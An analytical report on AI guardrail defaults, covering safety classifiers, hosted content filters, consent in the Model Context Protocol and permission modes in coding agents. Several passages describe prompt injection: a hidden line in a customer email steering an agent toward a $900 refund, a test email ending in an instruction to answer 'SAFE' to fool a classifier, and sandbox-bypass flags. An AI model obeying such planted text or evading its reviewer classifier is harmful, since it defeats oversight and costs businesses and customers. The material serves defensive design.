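On Meta's English test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 per cent of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the safe ones. If 100 of the shop's next 10,000 replies are unsafe, a classifier with those rates would catch 69 of them and also flag 1,089 of the 9,900 safe replies, so about 94 per cent of its alarms would be false. The shop would probably get better results, since test sets tend to contain more borderline cases than customer service does. In tests in seven other languages, the classifier flagged only 3 per cent of the safe replies but caught 43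 per cent of the unsafe ones.

A content list also covers some of an agent's risks poorly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the previous version, Llama Guard 3, which flagged 85 per cent of a curated set of violations but only 54 per cent of the injections in AgentDojo, a test of attempts to hijack an agent with planted text. The false-block rates were similar, at 9 and 10 per cent. Meta's list has no category for instructions hidden in an email, which may be the shop's most expensive risk.

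### A policy from the developer

gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a written policy and the text to classify, and outputs a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI released it in two sizes, 120b and 20b, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI suggested that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find fake reviews. A general list of harms would hardly include either.

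Mozilla.ai publishes a library for running guardrail models from different makers. Its page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows that the developer must choose a policy. If the model's answer contains no readable verdict, the content does not pass the check.

A policy can be very short. UC San Diego's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the university, contains one with a single rule: "A request violates this policy if it asks for credentials or secret keys." Suppose the shop adopts this rule, finds that it stops customers who have lost their own keys, and adds the words "that belong to somebody other than the sender". Read literally, the two wordings give these verdicts:

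| Message to the shop | Original rule | Rule with the added words |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the password for your warehouse system?" | Violation | Violation |
| "I've lost my API key. Can you send me a new one?" | Violation | Allowed |
| "Here is my API key. Why doesn't it work?" | Allowed | Allowed |

Adding eight words to the rule lets the second customer through without retraining the classifier. But the classifier can't tell from the message whose key it is, so a thief can get through by writing "my". The shop still needs code that checks the customer's account before it sends out a key. Neither wording of the rule catches the third message, in which the customer exposes a key without asking for one, so the shop needs a separate rule about leaks.

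### OpenAI's measurements and stated limits

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from three tests. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The other two tests used public datasets and measured F1, a score that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were right. One of those datasets, ToxicChat, consists of messages that users sent to a chatbot.

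| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general model | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the safety training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

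The 46.3 per cent score understates accuracy on individual policies, because a model has to get every policy right at once. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would get all five right just under half the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy on a single one. The safety training clearly helped, since the larger model scored 32.5 per cent before it. Model size made little difference, which helps developers who have to pay for the hardware.

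OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks. It also says the model can be too slow and expensive to run on all content. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review, and sometimes runs the slower review in the background. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power in some launches.

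For a large platform with years of moderation decisions, a trained classifier may therefore be better and cheaper. The shop has no such record to train on, and if it gets only a few dozen complaints a day, it can use a slow model.

OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. Developers who use the reasoning to find out why a message failed may rewrite the wrong sentence in the policy.

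The text under review can also contain an attack on the classifier. OpenAI ran a chat test in which a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger version resisted 73 per cent of the time and the smaller one 51 per cent, and both did worse than the models they came from. OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chat, and the test didn't involve classification. But Mozilla.ai's library uses much the same arrangement, with the policy in the system message and the text under review in the user's message. The shop should at least test the classifier on an email that ends with an instruction to answer "SAFE".

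Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page gives false-block rates of 10 per cent on XSTest and 44 per cent on OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Mozilla.ai lists no policy with these results, so a poorly fitting policy may have caused some of the false blocks.

### Hosted filters with adjustable and locked settings

Google's *Safety settings* describes five adjustable filters for its Gemini models, covering harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, all five are off by default because Google considers the models' own behaviour safe enough for most uses. Google always blocks "core harms", such as content that endangers children, and customers cannot change that.

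Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, lists another locked filter, which stops replies that risk exposing sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers. This rule is harder to justify for every app, because an accounting app may have a good reason to show users their own account numbers, whereas no honest developer needs child abuse material.

Customers can turn off blocking with either `BLOCK_NONE`, which still returns Google's ratings, or `OFF`, which doesn't. Customers who want to test a filter before enforcing it need `BLOCK_NONE`.

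Google's thresholds also work differently in different products. In the Gemini API, a filter acts on the probability that content is harmful, regardless of how severe the harm is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the cloud version uses both probability and severity by default. If a developer moves an application from one version to the other and keeps the old thresholds, different messages may get through.

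According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to the older version of its portal, Azure blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content rated medium or high in severity by default. Any customer can tighten a filter to block low-severity content too, or loosen it to block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or make it report content without blocking it.

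| Classifier or service | Who defines the harms | What happens if the developer changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, though developers can edit the list | It outputs a verdict, and the application decides what to do |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI | It returns flags and scores and blocks nothing |
| gpt-oss-safeguard in Mozilla.ai's library | The developer | It doesn't run without a policy |
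| Gemini API | Google | It blocks core harms; the adjustable filters are off |
| Azure | Microsoft | It blocks medium and high severity in four categories |

Azure's defaults don't suit the shop's agent very well. By default, Azure checks the user's prompt for jailbreaks but doesn't check documents for hidden instructions, and the coffee-machine email counts as a document. Microsoft can't simply turn the document check on for everybody, because it works only if the developer marks which parts of the prompt are documents.

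Microsoft accepts applications to switch filters off only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) described the effect on a startup that handles sensitive material. The startup had already chosen the loosest setting, but Azure still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk. Removing the doubtful passages didn't help. Microsoft then rejected the startup's application with the reason "Unmanaged", and told Bell that it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer. This is one side of one dispute, but the refusal is consistent with Microsoft's published rules, which shut out small firms even when they have a legitimate need.

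The severity setting is also easy to misread. "Low" is the strictest choice because it flags everything from low severity upwards, yet Microsoft's overview of the feature labels Low "Least restrictive" and High "Most restrictive". A Microsoft how-to guide advises developers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, but developers who do this get the weakest filter that is still on. As with the value 1 in libcurl, developers who are trying to be careful are the most likely to make this mistake.

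### Does one list of harms fit everyone?

A trained classifier learns its maker's strictness along with how to recognise harmful content. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained each image classifier under one of five policies and tested it under all five. The first policy treated every image as safe, and a classifier trained on it called everything safe and scored zero on the other four. One trained on the strictest policy did badly on the two most lenient. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, gave better results from the same data, so the training method explains part of the problem.

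Guardrail models differ in how they balance misses against false blocks. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models had much higher rates of false blocks than of misses, while other models let too much unsafe content through. A developer who installs one of these models also adopts its trade-off, probably without knowing it.

A classifier that balances missed unsafe content against wrongly blocked safe content well at one checkpoint may not do so at the next. In the same tests, the classifier PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6 per cent of unsafe user prompts and wrongly blocked 9.1 per cent of safe ones, but its F1 on final replies was only 30 per cent. The shop would lose most of the benefit if it chose PolyGuard-8B for its results on prompts and then used it to check the agent's replies.

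Performance also depends on the field. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which is unrelated to the similarly named classifier, tested 19 guardrail models on safety policies from eight domains. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 80 per cent of the violations in one part of the test and 27 per cent in another. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety never caught more than about 13 per cent, partly because many of the policies contained rules that the filter's general list was not designed to cover.

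False blocks also affect some users more than others. *Not Safe for All* (2026) cites studies going back to 2017 in which moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive, and reports a similar problem with dialects in image generators' filters. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text that resembles African American English, even when the text doesn't state the writer's race. If two of the shop's customers report the same broken coffee machine, the filter might block one of them because of grammar or spelling.

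The shop may never learn that its chatbot wrongly blocked a customer. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people who were wrongly denied access to complain, but a customer who gets an error may shop elsewhere instead.

Writing one's own policy doesn't solve this problem. A policy about refund fraud may not mention dialect, but the model that applies it may still have learned the association from its training data. The maker can better correct this, as OpenAI partly did with its 69,000 examples. The integrator can test for it by sending the same complaint in several dialects.

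The evidence is therefore against a single list and cut-off for everyone, but it is much weaker against a short list of fixed rules for severe harms. Nobody in these studies argues that some developers need a chatbot that helps make nerve gas. The disputed cases mostly involve ordinary speech, professional work and industry-specific rules.

### Can developers write a usable policy?

If a model applies whatever policy it receives, the quality of that policy matters a great deal. *LPG* (2026) tested three models with and without a policy. Without one, their accuracy was 12 to 20 percentage points lower because they mostly answered "safe", so they were using the policy when they had it. They were also sensitive to the order of its rules. Shuffling the rules alone led Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to give inconsistent verdicts on about 20 per cent of the cases, or about 11 per cent with its reasoning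 mode on.

A developer could easily miss this, because the average accuracy hardly changed. For Qwen3-4B it fell from 75.6 to 72.8 per cent, and in reasoning mode it rose slightly. Shuffling mostly replaced one set of errors with another. For the shop, moving the rule about gift cards to the top of the policy could change the verdict on an unrelated complaint.

Rewording a policy is riskier because its meaning may change. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had three people check whether rewritten policies were equivalent to the originals. They compared the versions on strength of prohibition, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, defaults and risk tolerance. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed on all six points.

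These six points are also a useful checklist for a first draft. UC San Diego's rule about secret keys is clear about what it forbids, but it has no exceptions or instructions for doubtful cases. If a customer writes "I can't log in, what should I do?", the model has to classify the message without guidance on whether it counts as asking for credentials.

Classifiers can be trained to follow policies better, but the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar policies. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark to a small classifier's training data raised its score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but the gains on two other benchmarks were much smaller. Developers with unusual rules therefore can't rely on published scores and have to test the classifier on their own policy.

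*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a good way to do this. It pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and counts the pair as correct only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that ignores the policy and always gives the same verdict gets half the individual answers right but none of the pairs. The shop could test the lost-key message the same way, under the old and new wording.

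These experiments show that models can be sensitive to a policy's wording and layout. The researchers didn't ask ordinary developers to write the policies, so the results don't show how good a typical developer's first attempt would be.

### Ready-written policies for teenagers

On 24 March 2026, five months after releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI published six prewritten policies to help developers of applications that teenagers use. The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods.

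OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams "often struggle" to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because the work takes both knowledge of the subject and expertise in AI. This can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or filters that block too much. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation that advised on the policies, said that many developers were "starting from scratch".

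The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* connects the release with a growing number of lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT. The lawsuits may explain why OpenAI chose this subject, but the difficulty it described is still real. A developer who builds a homework app is unlikely to know where researchers draw the line between ordinary talk about dieting and content that encourages an eating disorder.

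These policies are templates. OpenAI could hardly have made them a default, because gpt-oss-safeguard cannot detect whether an application's users are teenagers. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and leaves developers to adapt them to their own products, which they know better than OpenAI does.

OpenAI supplies a set of test cases with each policy and tells developers to run them before putting an edited version into use. This makes it much easier to notice an accidental change of meaning. But if a martial arts school deliberately loosens the rule on dangerous activities so that its app can discuss sparring, some test cases may fail because their labels follow OpenAI's original wording. The school's developer then has to decide which failures are mistakes.

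## The Model Context Protocol and consent left to the host application

So far the shop's agent has had its mailbox and refund tools built in. Many companies now connect their agents to tools that somebody else runs. They usually do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for the messages between an AI application and a tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

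Protocol designers control even less than library developers do, because a protocol is only a document. A developer can write software that exchanges the right messages and ignores everything else in the document.

### A refund as an MCP tool call

The host is the application the clerk uses, and it passes text to and from the model. The server is a program that offers tools. It may run on the clerk's computer or belong to another company, such as the shop's payment provider. The client is a connector inside the host, and the host creates one client for each server.

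The client first sends the payment server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, and the host gives this list to the model. When the model proposes a refund, the client sends a message like this one, which follows the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) but omits some technical fields:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
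  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "1042", "amount": 140 }
  }
}
```

The server pays out the money and returns a result, which the client passes back to the model.

The host can prompt the user for consent when somebody connects the payment server, and again just before the client sends the call. A guardrail library in the host would compare the $140 with the shop's limit at the second of these points.

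When a call arrives, the server can check authorization, meaning whether this caller may use the tool at all. If the payment company has set this up, the clerk logs in through a browser and approves the connection, and the client receives an access token to attach to every request. If the token covers only reading orders, the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) allow the server to reject a refund and name the missing permission. The client can then send the clerk back to the browser to grant it. The server can also leave `issue_refund` off the tool list for callers who lack that permission, so that it never reaches their models.

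Authorization doesn't replace consent. If a hidden line in the customer's email leads the model to propose a $900 refund, the call arrives with the clerk's valid token, so the server will accept it unless the server has its own limit.

Nothing in the call shows whether anybody approved it, either. A server can request more input, and the host may then show the clerk a form. But the host also returns the answer, so a careless host could fill in the form automatically. A payment company that wants better evidence of approval has to ask the clerk on its own web page, and MCP has a mode that lets the server send the clerk there.

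### What the specification requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses capitalized keywords to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and OPTIONAL marks a free choice. According to the protocol's overview page, the words have these meanings only when capitalized.

| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
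|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitize outputs | Server | MUST |
| Distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Use authorization at all | Server and client | OPTIONAL |
| Check that each access token was issued for this server | Server that uses authorization | MUST |
| Let a person deny tool calls | Host application | SHOULD |
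| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the inputs first | Client | SHOULD |
| Obtain explicit consent before every tool call | Host | "must", in lower case |

The rule in the last row, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", isn't binding under the maintainers' own convention because its "must" is lower-case, though it sounds like one of the strictest in the specification. The maintainers also concede on the same page that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

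Some of the capitalised rules are hard to test. A server has to "implement proper access controls", but authorization is optional and the maintainers don't define "proper". A weather server can presumably let everyone in and still comply, while a refund server can't.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project does require consent in one situation, when an MCP server is a proxy that logs in to another company's service on a user's behalf. An attacker can exploit an insecure proxy to gain access to the user's account. In its November 2025 security guidance, the project therefore says that proxies MUST obtain consent for each client separately before sending the user on to the other service. A proxy can do this because the login sends the user's browser through it, so it can show a consent page.

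Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, claimed in June that the specification "does not define normative security requirements", meaning binding ones. This is wrong, and was wrong when Syed wrote it, because servers that use authorization already had to check that tokens were meant for them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, date that rule to June 2025. It would be correct to say, more narrowly, that no binding rule makes a host ask the clerk before a refund.

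Syed's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper rather than a standard, and was due to expire on 3 December 2026. Part of its advice went out of date in July, when MCP's maintainers removed the opening handshake. Syed had advised that servers refuse tool calls until that handshake was complete.

### Why the host has to ask

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent. Its first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", so the host does the complicated work. The host also keeps the full conversation, so it at least has evidence of whether a refund request came from a clerk or from a stranger's email. A payment server can't tell, because it receives only an order number and an amount.

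The maintainers also don't know what a host looks like or who uses it. A chat window can easily show a prompt before each refund, but an agent that processes returned goods overnight has nobody to prompt, and a voice assistant has no screen to show the inputs on. If the maintainers required a prompt everywhere, a host could comply with a button that clerks learn to press without reading the request. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists this kind of approval fatigue as a threat.

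The drawback of leaving consent to the host application is that two applications can use the same payment server and protect the shop very differently. Suppose the shop's guardrail library holds refunds over $100, and a colleague connects another application to the same server. That application can refund $900 without going through the check. A limit in the server would cover both applications, and the payment company could enforce it without knowing anything about either interface.

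Approval in the host can't make up for a faulty server either. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a flaw at the project management software company Asana that mixed data between customers in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 companies. Employees at those companies couldn't have prevented it by reading approval prompts more carefully.

A guardrail library's author has more control over consent than a protocol's author, because the library runs inside the host. The library can hold every refund until a function supplied by the integrator returns an answer, and it can fail to start without one. The integrator must then decide how refunds are approved, but can still write a function that approves all of them.

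### Tools that describe their own risks

The maintainers added annotations in March 2025 to help hosts decide when to ask for consent. Annotations are labels that a server attaches to its own tools.

| Annotation | What it tells the host | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | True |
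| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside parties | True |

A host that follows the protocol's cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data. The host might run a read-only tool without asking the user, but warn them before running a destructive one.

The server's developer writes the labels, which is an obvious weakness. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers warned that "an untrusted server can lie" and delete files with a tool marked read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had raised this problem when he reviewed the original proposal, asking how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation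 a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

The documentation for one of the official software kits, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, is stricter and advises clients never to base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers. That seems too strict, because if an unknown server marks a tool as destructive and the host accepts the label, the worst result is an unnecessary prompt.

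Even accurate labels don't help the shop much. A refund adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so the payment company could truthfully mark `issue_refund` as non-destructive. The label also applies to the whole tool rather than to each call, so it is the same for a $5 refund and a $900 one.

A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent can use. Reading email is fairly safe until the agent can also issue refunds. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a similar case, in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry with a tool that runs code. By March, developers had proposed five sets of further annotations, partly to help hosts notice such combinations. A host could use them to mark a session once the agent has read untrusted text, and require more approvals from then on.

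### Changes up to July 2026

The wording on consent has hardly changed since the first version. The page on tools (Model Context Protocol, 2024) already recommended that a person be able to deny calls, and the overview (Model Context Protocol, 2024) already used the lower-case "must".

The rules on authorization changed much more. As Zhou and colleagues recount, the first version had no mandatory authentication, which suited tools running on the user's own computer. In March 2025 the maintainers adopted OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets an application act for a user without receiving the user's password. They added the check on tokens in June, and in November they made a safer way for clients to identify themselves the preferred one. These rules apply only to developers who use authorization, which was optional in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) and still is.

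In the largest change, on 28 July 2026, the maintainers removed the protocol's handshake and sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Previously, a client and server opened a session with a handshake, and the server issued an ID that the client attached to later requests. Each request now contains everything needed to process it, so a company can run many copies of a server and send each request to any of them.

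Before the release, SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reported that the revision shifts critical security responsibilities "from the protocol itself to developers and platform operators". The article relies on an analysis by Akamai, which sells security services. The claim is partly right about sessions. Suppose the payment server prepares a refund in one call and sends the money in the next. It now has to return a handle, such as `refund_1042`, which the model includes in the second call. If the server doesn't check who is using the handle, another caller can try `refund_1043`. The maintainers advise servers to check authorization every time, but they label this advice non-normative. Developers already had to protect the old session IDs, which servers also issued, but now each developer has to design the mechanism.

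Akamai also warned about a new option that copies selected tool inputs into message headers, where intermediate computers can read and log them. A developer who selects a customer's card number would expose it. The specification recommends against copying sensitive inputs but doesn't forbid it.

In other areas the July revision made the protocol stricter. If a login response names the authorization server that sent it, the client must now check that name against the one it expected. The client also must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. Servers can no longer send the host unprompted requests and may ask for input only in reply to a call. SecurityWeek mentions several of these improvements, but not in its headline claim. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP and benefits from good news about it, argues that the revision lets a company's platform team govern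 MCP centrally.

SecurityWeek's claim doesn't apply to consent, because the protocol never enforced consent. The maintainers do seem to be removing one consent principle. In mid-July, the overview page on the Model Context Protocol site said that users "must" (again in lower case) approve any request by a server to use the host's model. The maintainers have since deprecated that feature, and their June draft of the new overview had already omitted the principle.

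### Servers that anyone can call

Two studies have measured how many MCP servers on the public internet require a login. Zhou and colleagues looked for candidates in two databases of internet-connected machines, and Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, combined eleven sources, including software registries and MCP directories. Both studies then contacted the candidates to confirm that they were live MCP servers.

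| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in May 2026 | Four scans from 15 to 24 July 2026 |
| Confirmed servers | 7,973 | 640 in total, 464 of them in the scan of 21 July |
| Servers that needed no credentials | 3,233 (40.6%) | 106 of the 464 (22.8%) |
| Servers without OAuth | 5,545 (69.5%) | 380 of the 414 tested in depth (91.8%) |

The last row is easy to misread, because a server without OAuth may still require a password-like key. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 29 per cent of servers did. Padilla's percentages are probably also too high for public servers overall, because the scans confirmed only servers that answered the first message successfully, which excluded any that demanded a login at that point. Many servers were also short-lived, with 193 of the 464 gone three days later.

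An open server isn't always a mistake. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and it let anyone look up more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

An approval prompt in the host can stop a model's mistakes, but it would not have protected those customers. An attacker can write their own client and call the server directly, so only the server can block unauthorized access.

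Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth for login and found at least one flaw in every one. On 72 of them, the consent page did not show the address that would receive the login result, so users could unknowingly approve access for an attacker. On 114, anyone could register a new client with any address for receiving that result. The researchers chose servers they could test, so these rates may not hold for the rest. In July, MCP's maintainers deprecated the registration method behind the second flaw but kept it available for older systems.

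### How hosts differ

There seems to be no comparable measurement of how often hosts ask for consent. The best evidence is a March blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers, which describes current practice without giving a sample or method. According to the post, hosts vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults for unlabelled tools. Most treat a server as trusted once somebody has installed it and make no further distinctions. None showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts, so a clerk asked to approve `issue_refund` wouldn't see any annotations describing what kind of tool it was. GitHub has a read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of users turn on.

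The maintainers attribute some of the variation to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which restricts the files and networks an agent can reach. Businesses want more annotations than MCP has. An agent's maker has to choose between these preferences when deciding what the agent may do without asking.

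## Default permissions in coding agents and personal agents

The maker of a coding agent faces the same choices as the author of a guardrail library, but the agent's integrator and end user are usually the same person, a programmer who can refuse a command before it runs or turn the checks off. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how often programmers do each, so there is decent evidence of what happens to a strict default in practice.

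### What Codex and Claude Code allow at the start

Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to repair the refund page. OpenAI's Codex has two settings that limit what the agent can do. The sandbox mode determines what a command can reach, and the operating system enforces it whatever the model writes. The approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask. With the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking. Network access is off, and Codex asks before it uses the network or works outside the folder.

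Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks the developer before most edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the developer. Manual used to be the default, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions start in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code on every paid plan.

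| The agent wants to | Codex, default settings | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project folder | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| Run the project's tests | Runs inside the sandbox | Asks | The classifier decides |
| Install a package that the project already lists | Asks, because this needs the network | Asks | The classifier normally allows it |
| Send the finished repair to the project's own repository | Asks, for the same reason | Asks | The classifier normally allows it |
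| Alter the structure of the live database | Asks, if the database is on another machine | Asks | The classifier normally blocks it |

Codex places fewer limits on actions inside the folder than on actions that reach outside it. A malicious package can still damage the project's files, but it can't send out the shop's passwords. Codex also keeps a few places in the folder read-only, including `.codex`, which can hold Codex's own settings. In a folder without version control, it recommends starting with no write access, presumably because nobody could undo a bad edit there. It always asks before using a connected MCP tool that the server marks as destructive, even if the server also marks the tool as read-only.

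In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the developer has written. It then allows most reading and most edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier blocks a long list of actions, such as downloading code and running it immediately, deploying to production, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The developer can lift many of these blocks by specifically asking for the action. For example, saying "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) doesn't lift the block unless the developer also names the branch.

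The classifier reads the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Claude Code removes the results of earlier tool calls from its classifier requests, so a hidden instruction in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer, and users can't change either limit.

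Anthropic chose a stricter default for unattended runs. Since version 2.1.302, these start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance. Under this default, an agent processing the shop's returns overnight would issue no refunds until somebody wrote a rule allowing them.

### Aider and OpenClaw

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses Aider, an open-source coding tool for the terminal, as its example of an agent with no sandbox. Any command Aider runs can access whatever the developer's account can, which on most laptops includes saved passwords and every other project.

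OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. Wang and colleagues describe its tiered defaults, which deny tools at the agent level and allow them inside a sandbox. Users can set permitted and forbidden tools for each agent in a configuration file. This gives them finer control than Codex's sandbox modes, but they have to know which tools are dangerous. OpenAI runs its own persistent agents of this kind in the Codex sandbox, with automated review.

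### How users loosen the defaults

A Codex user can turn on network access with one line in a settings file. Starting Codex with `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The flag's name serves as a warning, like pyca/cryptography's "hazmat" label, but OpenAI undermines it by also providing the alias `--yolo`.

Codex used to have a third route, `--full-auto`. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that in August OpenAI removed it from the command for unattended runs, and objects that the flag had merged the sandbox and the approval policy into one opaque setting. Users now set the two separately. Later that month, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) described a second change, to the Linux sandbox, which now blocks access to any path it can't evaluate.

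In Claude Code, a developer can click "don't ask again", write a rule that allows a type of command, or start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic recommends that last mode only for isolated machines and shows a warning the first time a developer uses it. By default, Claude Code still asks in this mode before running a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk. Anthropic made even this prompt optional in version 2.1.311 by adding the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, although the prompt had been close to a fixed rule and it is hard to imagine a reasonable objection to it.

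Anthropic is firmer about who may loosen the settings. A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or the mode without checks, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project doesn't get either mode with it. An employer can disable both modes for all staff. The shop would likewise want a refund limit that its owner can raise but a downloaded template can't.

### Open, partial and closed defaults in 21 products

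Wang and colleagues surveyed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen of the systems let people configure the agent's scope, meaning the files, tools or networks it can reach. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, and fourteen accept written policies. The last figure somewhat overstates what the products offer, because in five of the fourteen the policy can be ordinary prose that the agent's own model is supposed to follow, such as a refund limit typed into the shop agent's instructions.

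They also sort the products by what an agent may do before anyone configures it. An open default, as in Aider, allows everything. A partial default, as in Claude Code at the time, allows common actions and asks about dangerous ones. A closed default, which they attribute to Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, denies actions until somebody permits them.

The labels "open" and "closed" fit only loosely, because a product can be open for one action and closed for another. Codex edits files and runs commands by default, so "closed" describes little more than its restrictions on network access and on acting outside its folder. GitHub's Copilot CLI appears as open because it has a mode that skips approvals, and as closed because it asks users to trust each directory. The table above therefore lists each action separately.

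Their account of how permissions widen is more useful. Each "always allow" adds to what the agent can do, and most of the products never revoke it. Suppose that on Monday the shop's developer gets tired of approving test runs and allows every command that begins with `python`. The rule is broader than it looks, because a Python script can do almost anything the developer can. On Thursday the agent writes a script that deletes old orders, and the script runs without a prompt.

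Wang and colleagues call this scope creep. They count only two systems that support any narrowing of permissions, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator settings, although they note in an appendix that users can edit Claude Code's settings file. Hardly any product showed users how far an agent's permissions had grown.

Limiting when a permission applies is a partial remedy. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own setup, in which a user can approve a type of action for one session only. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as the one for `python`, when a session enters auto mode and restores them when the developer leaves that mode. A guardrail library could similarly give every exception to the refund limit an end date.

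### A second model as the reviewer

Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 products used intent anchoring, their term for automatically checking each action against what the user asked for. They treated this as a natural experiment. In their view, independent companies had all settled on human control because it was more reliable than anything automated.

The finding was out of date almost immediately. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of auto mode on 24 March, before the survey's cut-off, though only for one type of plan. OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in late April, and Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team customers in August. Both tools compare a proposed action with the user's request. The companies moved away from human review after measuring how people reviewed actions.

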